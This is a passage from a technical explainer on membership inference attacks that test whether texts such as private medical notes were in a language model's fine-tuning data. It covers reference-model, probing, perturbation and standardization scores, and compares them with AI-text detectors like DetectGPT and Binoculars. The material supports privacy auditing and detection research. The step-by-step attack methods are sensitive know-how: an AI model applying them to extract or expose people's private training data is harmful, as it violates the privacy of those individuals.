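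When the non-members came from i2b2, another collection of medical notes, the AUC for raw loss rose from 0.662 to 0.812, while the AUC with PubMedBERT as the reference fell slightly, from 0.900 to 0.881. Raw loss was probably detecting the difference between the two collections as well as membership.

A further experiment shows how a reference can exaggerate the evidence of membership. The target was a version of ClinicalBERT whose developers had put the patient's name at the start of every training text. With PubMedBERT as the reference, the AUC rose to 0.960, while the AUC of the raw loss fell to 0.561. The non-members had no names attached, so checking for a name at the start would have separated the groups almost perfectly. Training on texts in this format would also have lowered the target's loss relative to PubMedBERT's, even on unseen texts that began with a name.

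### Training a reference on the target's output

Later work moved from BERT to models that generate text from left to right. To get closer to the private domain than the starting model does, an investigator can use the target itself as a source of text. Fu, Wang and colleagues proposed this in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (2024). Their attack, SPV-MIA, has three steps:

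1. Prompt the target with short pieces of public text, preferably from a similar domain, and collect its continuations.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on these continuations. This copy is the reference.
3. Measure how far the text's probability exceeds the average probability of slightly altered versions, under both the target and the reference, and compare the results.

In the hospital example, the reference would learn the usual abbreviations and layout from the generated notes. Its loss on an unseen note might fall from 3.0 to about 2.4, which would remove most of the domain effect. The investigator needs no real notes for this, but still needs the target's token probabilities and the ability to fine-tune the starting model.

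The choice of reference data strongly affects how well a reference-based attack works. Fu and colleagues first tested an ordinary attack of this kind. Its AUC was 0.94 when the reference had trained on separate texts from the same distribution as the target's training data. The AUC fell to 0.71 when the reference had trained on other texts from the same domain, and to 0.66 when it had trained on unrelated texts. Raw loss had an AUC of 0.58.

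SPV-MIA was tested on four models and three datasets: Wikipedia articles (WikiText), short news items (AG News) and longer news articles (XSum). The table gives the results for LLaMA-7B, with the AUC first and the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate in brackets. The two middle rows use a single reference model's loss, although the paper labels them LiRA.

| Baseline | WikiText | AG News | XSum |
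|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw loss) | 0.605 (1.4%) | 0.580 (1.2%) | 0.594 (1.1%) |
| Starting model | 0.709 (11.2%) | 0.657 (8.7%) | 0.759 (12.2%) |
| Reference trained on public text from the same domain | 0.748 (15.0%) | 0.714 (11.5%) | 0.809 (18.5%) |
| SPV-MIA | 0.951 (64.2%) | 0.903 (39.5%) | 0.937 (42.0%) |

Most of SPV-MIA's gain comes from the reference rather than the altered texts. *Practical Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (2023), the paper's first version, reports that the AUC for GPT-J and LLaMA fell to between 0.63 and 0.66 without the reference but stayed between 0.86 and 0.92 without the altered texts.

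In the same version, the public reference data for WikiText was another collection of Wikipedia text, yet the AUC was only 0.748, so a matching subject is not enough. The target's own output may have matched the private data better in details such as formatting and the choice of articles, though the experiment does not isolate the cause. Unrelated prompts lowered SPV-MIA's AUC by at most 3.6%, which suggests that the target reproduces much of its fine-tuning domain whatever the prompt.

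### Whether the reference inherits memorized text

A reference trained on the target's output could also learn what the target memorized. If the target reproduces a private note word for word, the reference trains on that note too. In the hospital example, the reference's loss on the training note might then be 2.33 instead of 2.40, and the note's difference score would fall from 0.20 to 0.13. A reference trained on unlimited output would become a copy of the target, and every difference score would be zero.

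This effect seems to have been small in Fu and colleagues' experiments, where SPV-MIA's AUC was only slightly lower with generated reference data than with real texts that came from the same distribution but were not in the target's training data. A few thousand generated texts may reflect a dataset's general style but contain little information about most of its members. The effect could still matter for the most strongly memorized texts, which a model is most likely to reproduce.

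Ilić and colleagues tested a generated reference with their own score and found no benefit. The target was GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, fine-tuned on XSum. The AUC was 0.891 with a reference trained on the target's output and 0.895 with the starting model as the reference. The generated reference may have inherited enough of the target's memorization to cancel the benefit of learning the domain, or there may have been little domain effect to remove. One could distinguish these explanations by using the generated reference as the target and the starting model as its reference. If this identified the original members better than chance, some of their membership signal must have passed through the generated text.

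SPV-MIA also did much worse when Ilić and colleagues ran the released code on their own models. For GPT-J fine-tuned on WikiText, it identified 4.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55.4% in the original paper. Ilić and colleagues trained their target models for three passes over the data, while Fu and colleagues used ten with early stopping. More passes usually increase memorization, so the results do not necessarily conflict. However, SPV-MIA's high detection rates may not hold for lightly fine-tuned models.

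### In-context probing

*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, December 2025) avoids a second model by comparing the target's predictions with and without a hint. It builds on the observation that a model has less left to learn from a text it has already trained on. Lu, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on medical questions and answers, then briefly trained it again on a mixture of 1,000 members (texts from the fine-tuning data) and 1,000 non-members. The loss fell by an average of 0.368 on the non-members and 0.125 on the members.

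An outsider usually cannot train the target further, so the method puts a related example, called a probe, in the prompt. The probe can be a similar question and answer from a public dataset, or an altered copy of the text being tested, with some of its words masked or its answer rewritten by another model. The method tries several probes and records the largest increase in the answer's log-likelihood, and a small increase suggests membership.

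Both measurements include the target's knowledge of the domain, so much of it cancels, but differences in difficulty between answers do not. Suppose a probe raises the log-likelihood of a training answer from −60 to −55, and that of an unseen answer from −90 to −60. The smaller gain, 5 rather than 30, correctly identifies the training answer. But a short, easy answer that the model never trained on might go from −8 to −4. Its gain of 4 makes it look like a training answer, even though it could have gained at most 8 because log-likelihood cannot rise above zero.

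Lu and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of their models for two passes over each dataset. HealthCareMagic contains medical questions and answers, MedInstruct contains medical instructions and responses, and CNN-DM contains news articles with summaries. Members and non-members came from the same source, and a classifier that used only the words did little better than chance at telling them apart. The table gives the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, first for Llama-3.2-3B and then for Pythia-2.8B.

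| Method | HealthCareMagic | MedInstruct | CNN-DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 2.8% / 2.0% | 25.6% / 16.8% | 3.4% / 2.0% |
| Starting model as reference | 2.6% / 1.6% | 8.2% / 24.4% | 27.0% / 19.1% |
| Probes from a public dataset | 14.0% / 11.0% | 1.8% / 7.4% | 6.2% / 2.2% |
| Probes made from the tested text | 7.0% / 12.2% | 53.8% / 27.0% | 41.8% / 14.4% |
| SPV-MIA | 3.6% / 2.0% | 60.8% / 37.4% | 44.0% / 53.1% |

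Probes made from the tested text beat the starting model in five of the six comparisons, but SPV-MIA beat the probes in four. SPV-MIA had an advantage here because the researchers trained its reference model on held-out texts from the target's own dataset instead of on generated text.

Using the starting model as the reference sometimes worked worse than using no reference. On MedInstruct with Llama, it cut the true-positive rate from 25.6% to 8.2%. Subtracting the starting model's loss may have removed less variation due to text difficulty than it added due to domain adaptation, which is plausible when all the texts come from one narrow domain.

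Probing also depends on having similar data. When Lu and colleagues took the probes for HealthCareMagic from another medical question-and-answer dataset, they identified 18.8% of the Llama model's members at a 1% false-positive rate. With questions about fictional authors as probes, they identified 2.0%. When another model rewrote the probes, the results varied with the choice of that model, and the share of members identified on CNN-DM ranged from 12.4% to 39.4% across four rewriting models.

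### A score based on the target's errors

In January 2026, Ilić and colleagues returned to the starting model but used it differently. Their attack, EZ-MIA, examines only tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Training raises the probability of the correct next token, and the push on that token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. The push is therefore stronger where the model is wrong than where it is already confident in the correct token. A training text can leave evidence of its use at these positions even if the model still ranks another token first.

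For each such token, the attack subtracts the starting model's log-probability from the target's. It adds up the increases as P and the sizes of the decreases as N:

EZ(x) = P ÷ N

A high ratio suggests membership. If the changes in one text are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1, their sum is 0.3 and the ratio is 4. In another text with changes of 1.0, 3.0 and −1.0, the sum is ten times larger but the ratio is still 4. Using the ratio therefore keeps texts with large fluctuations from dominating the ranking. It doesn't remove a domain effect that raises the likelihood of nearly every token, since an unseen text from the same domain would also have a high ratio.

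The choice of tokens mattered more than the use of the ratio. In a smaller test on GPT-2 XL, the ratio had an AUC of 0.895 on wrongly predicted tokens and 0.797 on correctly predicted ones. Replacing the ratio with the average change at the wrongly predicted tokens gave 0.877, and using the share of those tokens that showed an increase gave 0.904.

In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned each model for three passes over 10,000 passages of 128 tokens, then tested it on those passages and 10,000 others. They updated all the parameters of the smallest GPT-2 model. For the larger models they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The table gives the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

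| Dataset and target | Difference score with starting model | SPV-MIA | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText, GPT-2 | 5.2% | 17.5% | 66.3% |
| WikiText, Llama-2 7B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| AG News, GPT-2 | 2.0% | 18.1% | 39.4% |
| AG News, Llama-2 7B | 3.8% | 15.8% | 46.7% |
| XSum, GPT-2 | 14.7% | 31.4% | 82.6% |
| XSum, Llama-2 7B | 5.5% | 5.3% | 17.6% |

EZ-MIA uses the same two models as the difference score in the second column, so its advantage comes entirely from how it combines the token probabilities. At the stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 14.0% of members for GPT-2 on WikiText and 2.0% for Llama-2. It did poorly on emails from the energy company Enron, where it identified at most 3.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate across four models, even though its AUC reached 0.886.

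EZ-MIA identified far more members after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. With Llama-2 fine-tuned on XSum, it identified 99.0% of members at a 1% false-positive rate after all the parameters were updated, compared with 17.6% after LoRA. For the smallest GPT-2, the rates were 82.6% and 1.5%. LoRA may protect the training data partly by changing the model less, so a fair comparison would also need to check that both versions had learned the task equally well.

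The attack's errors show that the starting model can be a poor baseline for short articles. With GPT-2 XL and articles of varying length, the non-members wrongly classified as members averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. The starting model had predicted these short articles unusually badly, so fine-tuning appeared to help them much more than it helped other unseen articles. Their average change in log-probability was 0.41, higher than the 0.30 for actual members.

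## Using the model as its own reference: DetectGPT and related scores

The starting model is a good reference only when a developer has fine-tuned a public model and the investigator knows which one. Another option is to get the baseline from the target itself, by altering the text slightly and computing the target's loss on the altered versions. If they are about as hard to predict as the original, their average loss estimates the text's difficulty:

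score = average target loss on altered versions − target loss on x

This is a difference score that uses altered texts in place of a reference model. The reference mismatch is now the difference in difficulty between the altered texts and the original.

### DetectGPT

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, used this idea to test whether a particular model had generated a text. The method has three steps:

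1. Hide random two-word spans until 15% of the words are hidden, and let T5, a gap-filling model, write replacements. Repeat this to get 100 rewrites.
2. Compute the log-probability of the original and of each rewrite under the suspected source model.
3. Subtract the rewrites' average log-probability from the original's, and divide by the rewrites' standard deviation.

The hypothesis is that rewriting a generated text lowers its probability, because generation favors probable wording, whereas rewriting a human text may raise or lower its probability. All four texts in this invented example have the same length.

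| Text | Log-probability | Average of rewrites | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated news article | −300 | −318 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Human news article | −380 | −382 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Human weather report | −150 | −151 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Opening of the Gettysburg Address | −42 | −102 | 12 | 5.0 |

A threshold on the raw log-probability would flag the weather report before the generated article. DetectGPT correctly ranks the article higher because rewrites of the weather report are just as easy to predict as the original. But it gives its highest score to the Gettysburg Address. A model that has memorized the speech assigns a high probability to its exact wording, so every rewrite is much less probable. Comparing a text with its rewrites controls for the difficulty of its subject and style, but not for memorization of its exact wording.

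Mitchell and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of curvature. If one pictures log-probability as a landscape over all possible texts, generated texts tend to lie near peaks, where a small step in most directions leads downhill. For a smooth function f and small random steps z that are equally likely in opposite directions:

f(x) − average of f(x + z) ≈ −½ × (sum of the second derivatives of f at x)

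The right side is large and positive near a sharp peak. The formula applies only if we treat rewrites as small steps in a space of meanings, because texts are not points in a continuous space.

The quality of the rewrites matters for the same reason. Replacing words at random makes nearly every text less probable, whoever wrote it, and worked poorly in the experiments. Larger versions of T5 gave better results than smaller ones.

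On news articles, DetectGPT's AUC averaged 0.97 over five open models with up to 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.83 for raw log-probability. On Wikipedia passages the figures were 0.92 and 0.82, and on stories 0.97 and 0.95. DetectGPT's AUC for news stayed above 0.8 even after T5 had replaced nearly a quarter of the generated text.

### The neighborhood attack

In the same year, Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) applied almost the same formula to membership inference in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*. They compared the target model's loss on a text with its average loss on 100 neighbors, each differing from the text by one word. The method differs slightly from DetectGPT because it changes much less of the text and does not divide by the standard deviation, although Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) call the two identical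 in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*.

BERT chose the replacement words. If BERT could not see the original word, it might turn "the soup was hot" into "the soup was cold", so the researchers left the word in place and blurred its internal representation. This made the substitute more likely to fit the meaning.

The target models were copies of the smallest GPT-2, each fine-tuned on short news items, tweets or Wikipedia passages. The table gives AUCs.

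| Baseline | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw loss) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Starting model | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Neighbors | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Model trained on other texts from the same source | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The neighbors were a slightly better baseline than the starting model but far worse than a matched reference model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the neighbor attack identified 8.3% of the news members, while the matched reference identified 18.9%. Mattern and colleagues describe their attack as competitive with the matched reference, but the two were close only at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or about 6 of the 60,000 news non-members.

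With one word changed, the method identified 8.3% of news members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with about 4% when two or three were changed. Using 5 neighbors instead of 100 reduced the share to 3.0%. In these experiments, keeping the neighbors equally difficult seems to have mattered more than avoiding near-copies, which share part of the membership signal.

The signal was also unusually strong because the researchers had fine-tuned their target models on small datasets. Duan and colleagues found that the same attack on Pythia performed close to chance on every data source except GitHub.

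### Standardizing each token

Rewriting takes a lot of computing time. Changing one word changes the context of every later word, so the source model has to process each of the 100 rewrites from the beginning. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by leaving the text as it is and considering which other tokens the model might have put at each position. A single run of the model over the text provides the probabilities of these alternatives.

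Let p_j(v) be the probability that the model gives to token v at position j, based on the actual preceding tokens. If the model chose the token itself, its log-probability would have this mean and variance:

μ_j = sum over v of p_j(v) × log p_j(v)

σ_j² = sum over v of p_j(v) × (log p_j(v))² − μ_j²

Because the context stays fixed, an imagined choice at one position doesn't affect the others. The choices are therefore independent, and both the means and the variances add up over the text. Standardizing the text's observed log-probability gives the score:

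score = (sum of log p_j(x_j) − sum of μ_j) ÷ √(sum of σ_j²)

The negative of μ_j is the entropy of the prediction, which is the expected loss at that position under the model's own distribution. It is low where one continuation is nearly certain and high where many are plausible. The numerator is again a difference score, the expected loss minus the actual loss, summed over the tokens, with the expected loss as the baseline.

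Two invented examples show the effect. After "She unlocked the door with her", a model gives "key" a probability of 0.8 and "card" 0.2, and the next word in the text is "card". After "On the table lay a", it gives "book" 0.2 and sixteen other nouns 0.05 each, and the next word is "book".

| | "card" (easy position) | "book" (open-ended position) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Log-probability | −1.61 | −1.61 |
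| Mean over possible tokens | −0.50 | −2.72 |
| Standard deviation | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Standardized score | −2.0 | +2.0 |

The two tokens have the same raw loss. After standardization, "card" counts as a surprise because another token was more probable, while "book" counts as evidence that the model wrote the text because it was the most probable of many options. For a text made of only these two tokens, the differences from the means cancel, so the Fast-DetectGPT score is zero.

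### Min-K% and Min-K%++

Membership tests use the same standardization but combine the tokens differently. An earlier score, Shi and colleagues' Min-K%, has no baseline. It averages the log-probabilities of the least probable fifth of the tokens. The hypothesis is that an unseen text contains a few words that the model gives low probability and a training text contains fewer. The score still depends on how predictable the text is, and Zhang and colleagues note in their DC-PDD paper that it tends to misclassify unseen texts made of common words as training data.

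Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, add the missing baseline. They standardize every token:

z_j = (log p_j(x_j) − μ_j) ÷ σ_j

Min-K%++ then averages only the lowest-scoring share of the tokens. In the example, the lower half contains only "card", so the Min-K%++ score is −2, while the Fast-DetectGPT score is 0. Fast-DetectGPT also adds up the variances of the whole text before dividing, whereas Min-K%++ divides each token's score by that token's own standard deviation. A shortfall of half a nat is therefore five standard deviations for a token where σ_j is 0.1, but a quarter of one where σ_j is 2.

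The researchers justify the score by arguing that training tends to make each training example a local peak of the model's probability. They derive this for continuous data and illustrate it with an image generator, where changing single pixels in the training pictures lowered their likelihood. For text, they instead check whether the observed token was more probable than the alternatives.

They also tested each part of the correction separately on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. The AUC was 0.680 with raw log-probabilities, 0.773 after subtracting the mean, 0.750 after dividing by the standard deviation, and 0.848 with both. The test used WikiMIA, in which the non-members are newer than the members, so the gain may partly reflect better detection of newer text.

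Standardization needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but many commercial services return probabilities for only a few tokens or for none. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing part of the distribution so that Fast-DetectGPT can use proprietary models for scoring.

### What the model's own expectations leave in

The model's expected loss corrects for how uncertain the model is about the next token at each position, but it doesn't measure how people, or a model that never trained on the text, would continue it.

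Suppose a model gives "Ishmael" a probability of 0.9 after "Call me". It may have learned this from a particular copy of *Moby-Dick* or from thousands of quotations elsewhere. The expected loss and the standardized score are the same in both cases. A model trained without that copy could distinguish them, because it would also predict "Ishmael" if the quotations were enough. A similar problem arises in detection when a person writes formulaic prose, such as a formal report, and keeps choosing the words to which the model assigns the highest probability.

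Strong memorization can even lower the score, because it lowers the expected loss as well as the actual loss. Suppose a model has memorized a text so well that it gives each token a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative the remaining 0.01. The expected loss is almost as low as the actual loss, and each token's standardized score is only 0.10. A text of 100 such tokens has a Fast-DetectGPT score of 1.0. If each token's probability rises to 0.999, the score falls to about 0.3.

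Rewriting the text avoids this problem, because changing a word in a memorized passage sharply raises the loss. Averaging only the lowest-scoring tokens also helps, because even those score about 0.1 in this memorized text, while an unseen text usually has several tokens well below zero.

If the scoring model generates a text by drawing every token at random from its full distribution, the log-probability at position j averages μ_j, so the text's Fast-DetectGPT score averages about zero. But Bao and colleagues report typical scores of about 3 for generated texts and near 0 for human ones. Their generated texts must therefore have been more predictable than random draws from the scoring model would be. That happens when a program samples only from the more probable tokens, or when developers have tuned the model to prefer them. The standardized score therefore tests for a preference for likely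 words, which many generators have but a machine-written text need not show.

### Results when the generator is unknown

A teacher or editor usually doesn't know which model might have written a text, and the makers of many models don't release them. The detector then has to score the text with another model, called a surrogate. Mitchell and colleagues found that DetectGPT worked less well with a surrogate. Bao and colleagues compared DetectGPT with their own method, using the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo as the surrogate. The table gives average AUCs.

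| Generator and scoring model | Raw log-probability | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, each scored by itself | 0.868 | 0.955 | 0.989 |
| ChatGPT, scored by the surrogate | 0.936 | 0.822 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4, scored by the surrogate | 0.821 | 0.623 | 0.906 |

With the surrogate, comparing a text with its rewrites worked worse than using no baseline. A surrogate does not rank close alternative wordings the way the generator does, so the rewrites may no longer be reliably less probable than the original text. Fast-DetectGPT still did better than raw log-probability. It was also about 340 times faster than DetectGPT, taking four minutes instead of 22 hours for the same job.

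In these surrogate tests, Fast-DetectGPT used GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, to supply the probabilities of alternative tokens and GPT-Neo to score them. The baseline is then the loss that GPT-Neo would assign to tokens drawn from GPT-J's predictions. The detector Binoculars also uses this kind of baseline, called cross-perplexity.

The AUCs behind these averages vary widely between generators. For news articles written by the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.935 when Llama 2 scored its own text but only 0.697 with the surrogate models. Bao and colleagues suggest that the AUC was lower because the surrogates had been trained on different data. The surrogates detected ChatGPT's text better than the older GPT-3's (0.962 against 0.870). The researchers suspect that tuning ChatGPT to be an assistant also pushed it toward high-probability tokens.

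Fast-DetectGPT detected 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a 1% false-positive rate. It detected 89% of GPT-4's texts, but at a false-positive rate of up to 10%, which is far too high to justify accusing individual students.

All of these generators date from 2023 or earlier, and the contrast between Llama 2 and ChatGPT suggests that the figures may not hold for current ones. A newer model could be easier to detect if its tuning makes it assign more probability to predictable words, or harder if its word probabilities differ from those of an old surrogate. The AUC therefore has to be measured again for each new generator.

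### Results for membership

The early membership results have not held up well either. The table gives average AUCs, with the WikiMIA and MIMIR figures taken from Zhang, Sun and colleagues and the last row from *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026). The WikiMIA and 2026 results are for the shortest texts in each test.

| Test | Raw loss | Reference model | Min-K% | Min-K%++ |
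|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, five models | 0.665 | 0.632 | 0.678 | 0.783 |
| MIMIR, largest Pythia | 0.549 | 0.587 | 0.559 | 0.587 |
| 2026 comparison, five open models | 0.622 | 0.527 | 0.623 | 0.594 |

On MIMIR, Min-K%++ matched the best of eight reference models without needing one. That is useful for an outsider, but an AUC of 0.587 is still close to chance. In the 2026 comparison, standardization gave slightly worse results than plain Min-K%, except on the longest texts, where it scored 0.602 against 0.582.

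The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. On WikiMIA, Min-K%++ beat Min-K% by about 0.14 to 0.17 on the three LLaMA models but by only about 0.04 on Pythia and Mamba. The 2026 comparison included no LLaMA model, but it did include a Pythia model, on which Min-K%++ scored 0.028 lower than Min-K%.

Neither WikiMIA nor the 2026 figures show how much of the AUC comes from membership. Das and colleagues' blind classifier found nearly all of WikiMIA's members without querying a model, and attacks without a reference model did no better than chance on Wang and colleagues' comparable groups of members and non-members.

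### Adding a prefix

Instead of altering the text, one can alter what comes before it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReCaLL*, put several known non-members in front of the text and measure how the average log-likelihood per token, LL, changes:

ReCaLL(x) = LL(x given the prefix) ÷ LL(x)

Both values are negative, so a ratio above 1 means that the prefix made the text less probable. Suppose the prefix changes the value from −2.0 to −2.4 for a training text, and from −3.0 to −3.1 for an unseen text. The ratios are 1.20 and 1.03, and the higher ratio suggests membership. The reasoning is that an unfamiliar prefix disrupts memorized predictions more than predictions based on general knowledge.

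On WikiMIA's shortest texts, ReCaLL averaged an AUC of 0.901, compared with 0.753 for Min-K%++ on the same models. On MIMIR, ReCaLL's average was between 0.533 and 0.565, depending on the size of the Pythia model, and the reference-model score did better on the three largest sizes.

The difference between the benchmarks suggests that the score may partly measure similarity to the prefix, not just membership. Xie and colleagues took the prefix texts from the test set's own non-members. On WikiMIA, these are recent articles, so they may help the model predict the other recent articles, which are all non-members too. A text gets a low ratio when the prefix makes it easier to predict. There is much less room for this effect on MIMIR, because its members and non-members come from the same period.

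*Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) criticizes the requirement for known non-members and the assumption that they all work equally well as prefixes. In response to the first objection, Xie and colleagues say that investigators can use texts newer than the model or write synthetic ones, and they report comparable results with synthetic prefixes. When they gave each text its own randomly chosen prefix, the AUC on the shortest texts fell from 0.882 to 0.690, which they attribute to each prefix needing its own threshold.

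### Changing the temperature

The membership score ACMIA calibrates the target's probabilities with an adjustable temperature. Temperature is a setting that makes a model's predictions more or less concentrated. At temperature T, the probability of token v becomes:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) ÷ (sum over all tokens u of p(u)^(1/T))

A temperature below 1 raises the probability of the most probable tokens and lowers that of the rest. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "card" in the earlier example falls from 0.20 to 0.06, while that of "book" rises from 0.20 to 0.50. The denominator has this effect because it depends on the probabilities of all the candidate tokens, so it corrects for how open the position is.

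Lowering the temperature very slightly from 1 changes a token's log-probability in proportion to log p_j(x_j) − μ_j, the same difference that Fast-DetectGPT sums. Temperature calibration is therefore closely related to per-token standardization, and like it, adjusts the target's predictions without adding information from outside the target. It also requires choosing a temperature, and one that suits a particular model or type of text may not suit another.

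### Shuffling the text

The detector Luminol-AIDetect compares a text with a shuffled version of itself. Shuffling keeps the vocabulary but destroys much of the word order, so the loss on the shuffled version mainly reflects how common the words are. Subtracting the original text's loss from the shuffled version's loss roughly measures how much the order helps the model predict the text. This difference should be large for text the model itself generated. Shuffling also requires no gap-filling model such as T5.

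A shuffled text gives a cruder estimate of difficulty than a rewrite with a few new words because it is a much more distant neighbor of the original. The gain from order also depends heavily on the type of text. Shuffling the items of a packing list hardly changes its loss, whoever wrote it, while shuffling a legal clause raises the loss sharply, even if a human wrote it.

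## Binoculars and cross-perplexity

A model's answer to an unusual request can be hard to predict without seeing the request. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) illustrates this with a passage that GPT-4 wrote when asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Falcon, an open model with 7 billion parameters, has a loss of 2.20 on this passage, well above the average for both human and machine text in the paper's data, so a threshold on the loss would classify the passage as human. DetectGPT also classified it as human, and the commercial detector GPTZero put the chance of machine authorship at 49.71%.

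The passage would be much less surprising to a model that had the request in its context, but a detector rarely has it. Other prompts make the continuation predictable whoever writes it. After "1, 2, 3," nearly every writer continues with "4, 5, 6", so the loss is low. Hans and colleagues' detector, Binoculars, estimates how high the loss would be if a machine had chosen the next token at each point in the text. It then divides the text's actual loss by this estimate, which they call the cross-perplexity.

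### Calculating the score

Two models process the same text. At each position j, a predicting model gives every possible token v a probability p_j(v), and a scoring model gives it q_j(v). For a text of n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × sum over j of log q_j(x_j)

cross-perplexity = −(1/n) × sum over j and v of p_j(v) × log q_j(v)

score = loss ÷ cross-perplexity

The cross-perplexity is the average loss the scoring model would have on tokens drawn from the other model's predictions, with the actual text as context at every position. Both models need the same vocabulary so that their probabilities refer to the same tokens.

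In an invented example, the text so far is "She looked at the stars through her". The predicting model gives "telescope" a probability of 0.7 and "window" 0.3, and the scoring model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The scoring model's expected loss is 0.7 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 1.61, or about 0.64. If the next word is "telescope", the actual loss is 0.22, about a third of the expected loss. If it is "window", the actual loss is 1.61, about two and a half times the expected loss. A low ratio of actual to expected loss over the whole text suggests machine authorship.

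The capybara passage has a loss of 2.20 nats per token and a score of 0.73, so its cross-perplexity must be about 2.20 ÷ 0.73 = 3.01. Binoculars classifies a text as machine-written if its score is below 0.901, the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the researchers' reference data. The passage's loss would have to reach about 0.901 × 3.01 = 2.71 for Binoculars to classify it as human-written. Its actual loss is high, but still about half a nat per token below that.

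### Which Falcon model does what

Binoculars uses the base model Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct. The paper is inconsistent about each model's role.

| Description | Scores the text | Supplies the predictions | Scores the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General formula | Model 1 | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| Explanation in words | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1 |
| Stated default | Falcon-7B-Instruct | Falcon-7B | Falcon-7B-Instruct |

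The order matters because cross-perplexity is not symmetric. Swapping the two models' roles in the telescope example changes the expected loss from 0.64 to 0.53.

The code follows the stated default. Hugging Face's *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Binoculars* (2024), a step-by-step reimplementation, uses Falcon-7B-Instruct for all the scoring and Falcon-7B for the predictions. It gives the capybara passage a score of 0.7566, which matches the official program but is slightly higher than the 0.73 in the paper. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) describe the same arrangement in the code they ran, but they call the base model the "observer", while Hugging Face uses that name for the Instruct model.

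The reimplementation also prints the losses token by token. The table matches some of them to words near the beginning of the capybara passage.

| Token | Actual loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| "cap", the start of "capybara" | 6.94 | 7.13 |
| "unlike" | 11.50 | 4.47 |
| "any" | 0.27 | 1.22 |
| "other" | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| "scientific" | 2.45 | 4.69 |

The word "capybara" is surprising, but it hardly affects the comparison, because so many nouns could have followed "a" that the expected loss is just as high. "Unlike" is much more surprising than a typical machine choice would be, which is evidence for a human author. The words "any", "other" and "scientific" are more predictable than expected.

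The first 100 characters alone score 1.04, on the human side of the threshold, partly because the cut happens to fall inside the word "groundbreaking" and leaves a fragment with a loss of 8.9. A few tokens can change the score of a short text considerably. Over the full 136-token passage, the many predictable tokens outweigh the few surprising ones.

### Why the score is not a likelihood ratio

A log-likelihood ratio subtracts one model's loss on a text from another's. Binoculars instead divides a model's loss by the cross-perplexity, which is not any model's loss on the actual text. According to the formula, replacing the last word of a text changes the loss but not the cross-perplexity, however strange the new word is.

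Subtracting instead of dividing would give the expected loss minus the actual loss, which is also the numerator of Fast-DetectGPT when that detector uses two models. This difference still would not be a likelihood ratio between machine and human authorship, because neither detector estimates how probable the text would be among human writers. Both use the loss expected of a machine as the baseline, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives no guarantee for a test of human against machine authorship.

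Like Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars relies on generators' tendency to produce predictable words. Text drawn at random from Falcon-7B's full distribution would score close to 1, which is also about the average Hans and colleagues report for human texts. Strings of random tokens score about 1.35, so Binoculars classifies them as human with high confidence.

Because the score is a quotient, a text with a cross-perplexity of 4 falls below 0.901 only if its loss is about 0.4 nats lower than expected, while a text with a cross-perplexity of 1 needs a loss only 0.1 nats lower. Formulaic or memorized human writing can therefore cross the threshold on a small absolute difference.

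### Why closely matched models work best

Cross-perplexity has two components:

cross-perplexity = entropy of the predictions + divergence between the models

The entropy measures how uncertain the predicting model is about the next token, and this term corrects for difficulty. The divergence is the extra loss caused by the scoring model's predictions differing from the predicting model's. It is zero when the models are identical and grows as they disagree. Because it depends on the two models as well as the text, it can introduce a reference mismatch.

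Suppose a scoring model has a loss of 3.0 on a human news article and 3.5 on a human poem. With a closely matched predicting model, the cross-perplexities might also be 3.0 and 3.5, so both texts score 1. If the predicting model instead predicts poetry poorly, it spreads its probability on the poem over many words to which the scoring model gives low probability, and the cross-perplexity rises to 4.4. The score falls to 0.80, and Binoculars wrongly classifies the poem as machine-written.

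Hans and colleagues similarly expect human word choices to differ from the scoring model's predictions more than another model's choices do, provided the two models resemble each other more than they resemble a person. In the search for memorized text in GPT-2's output, by contrast, a much smaller reference model was useful because it had memorized less.

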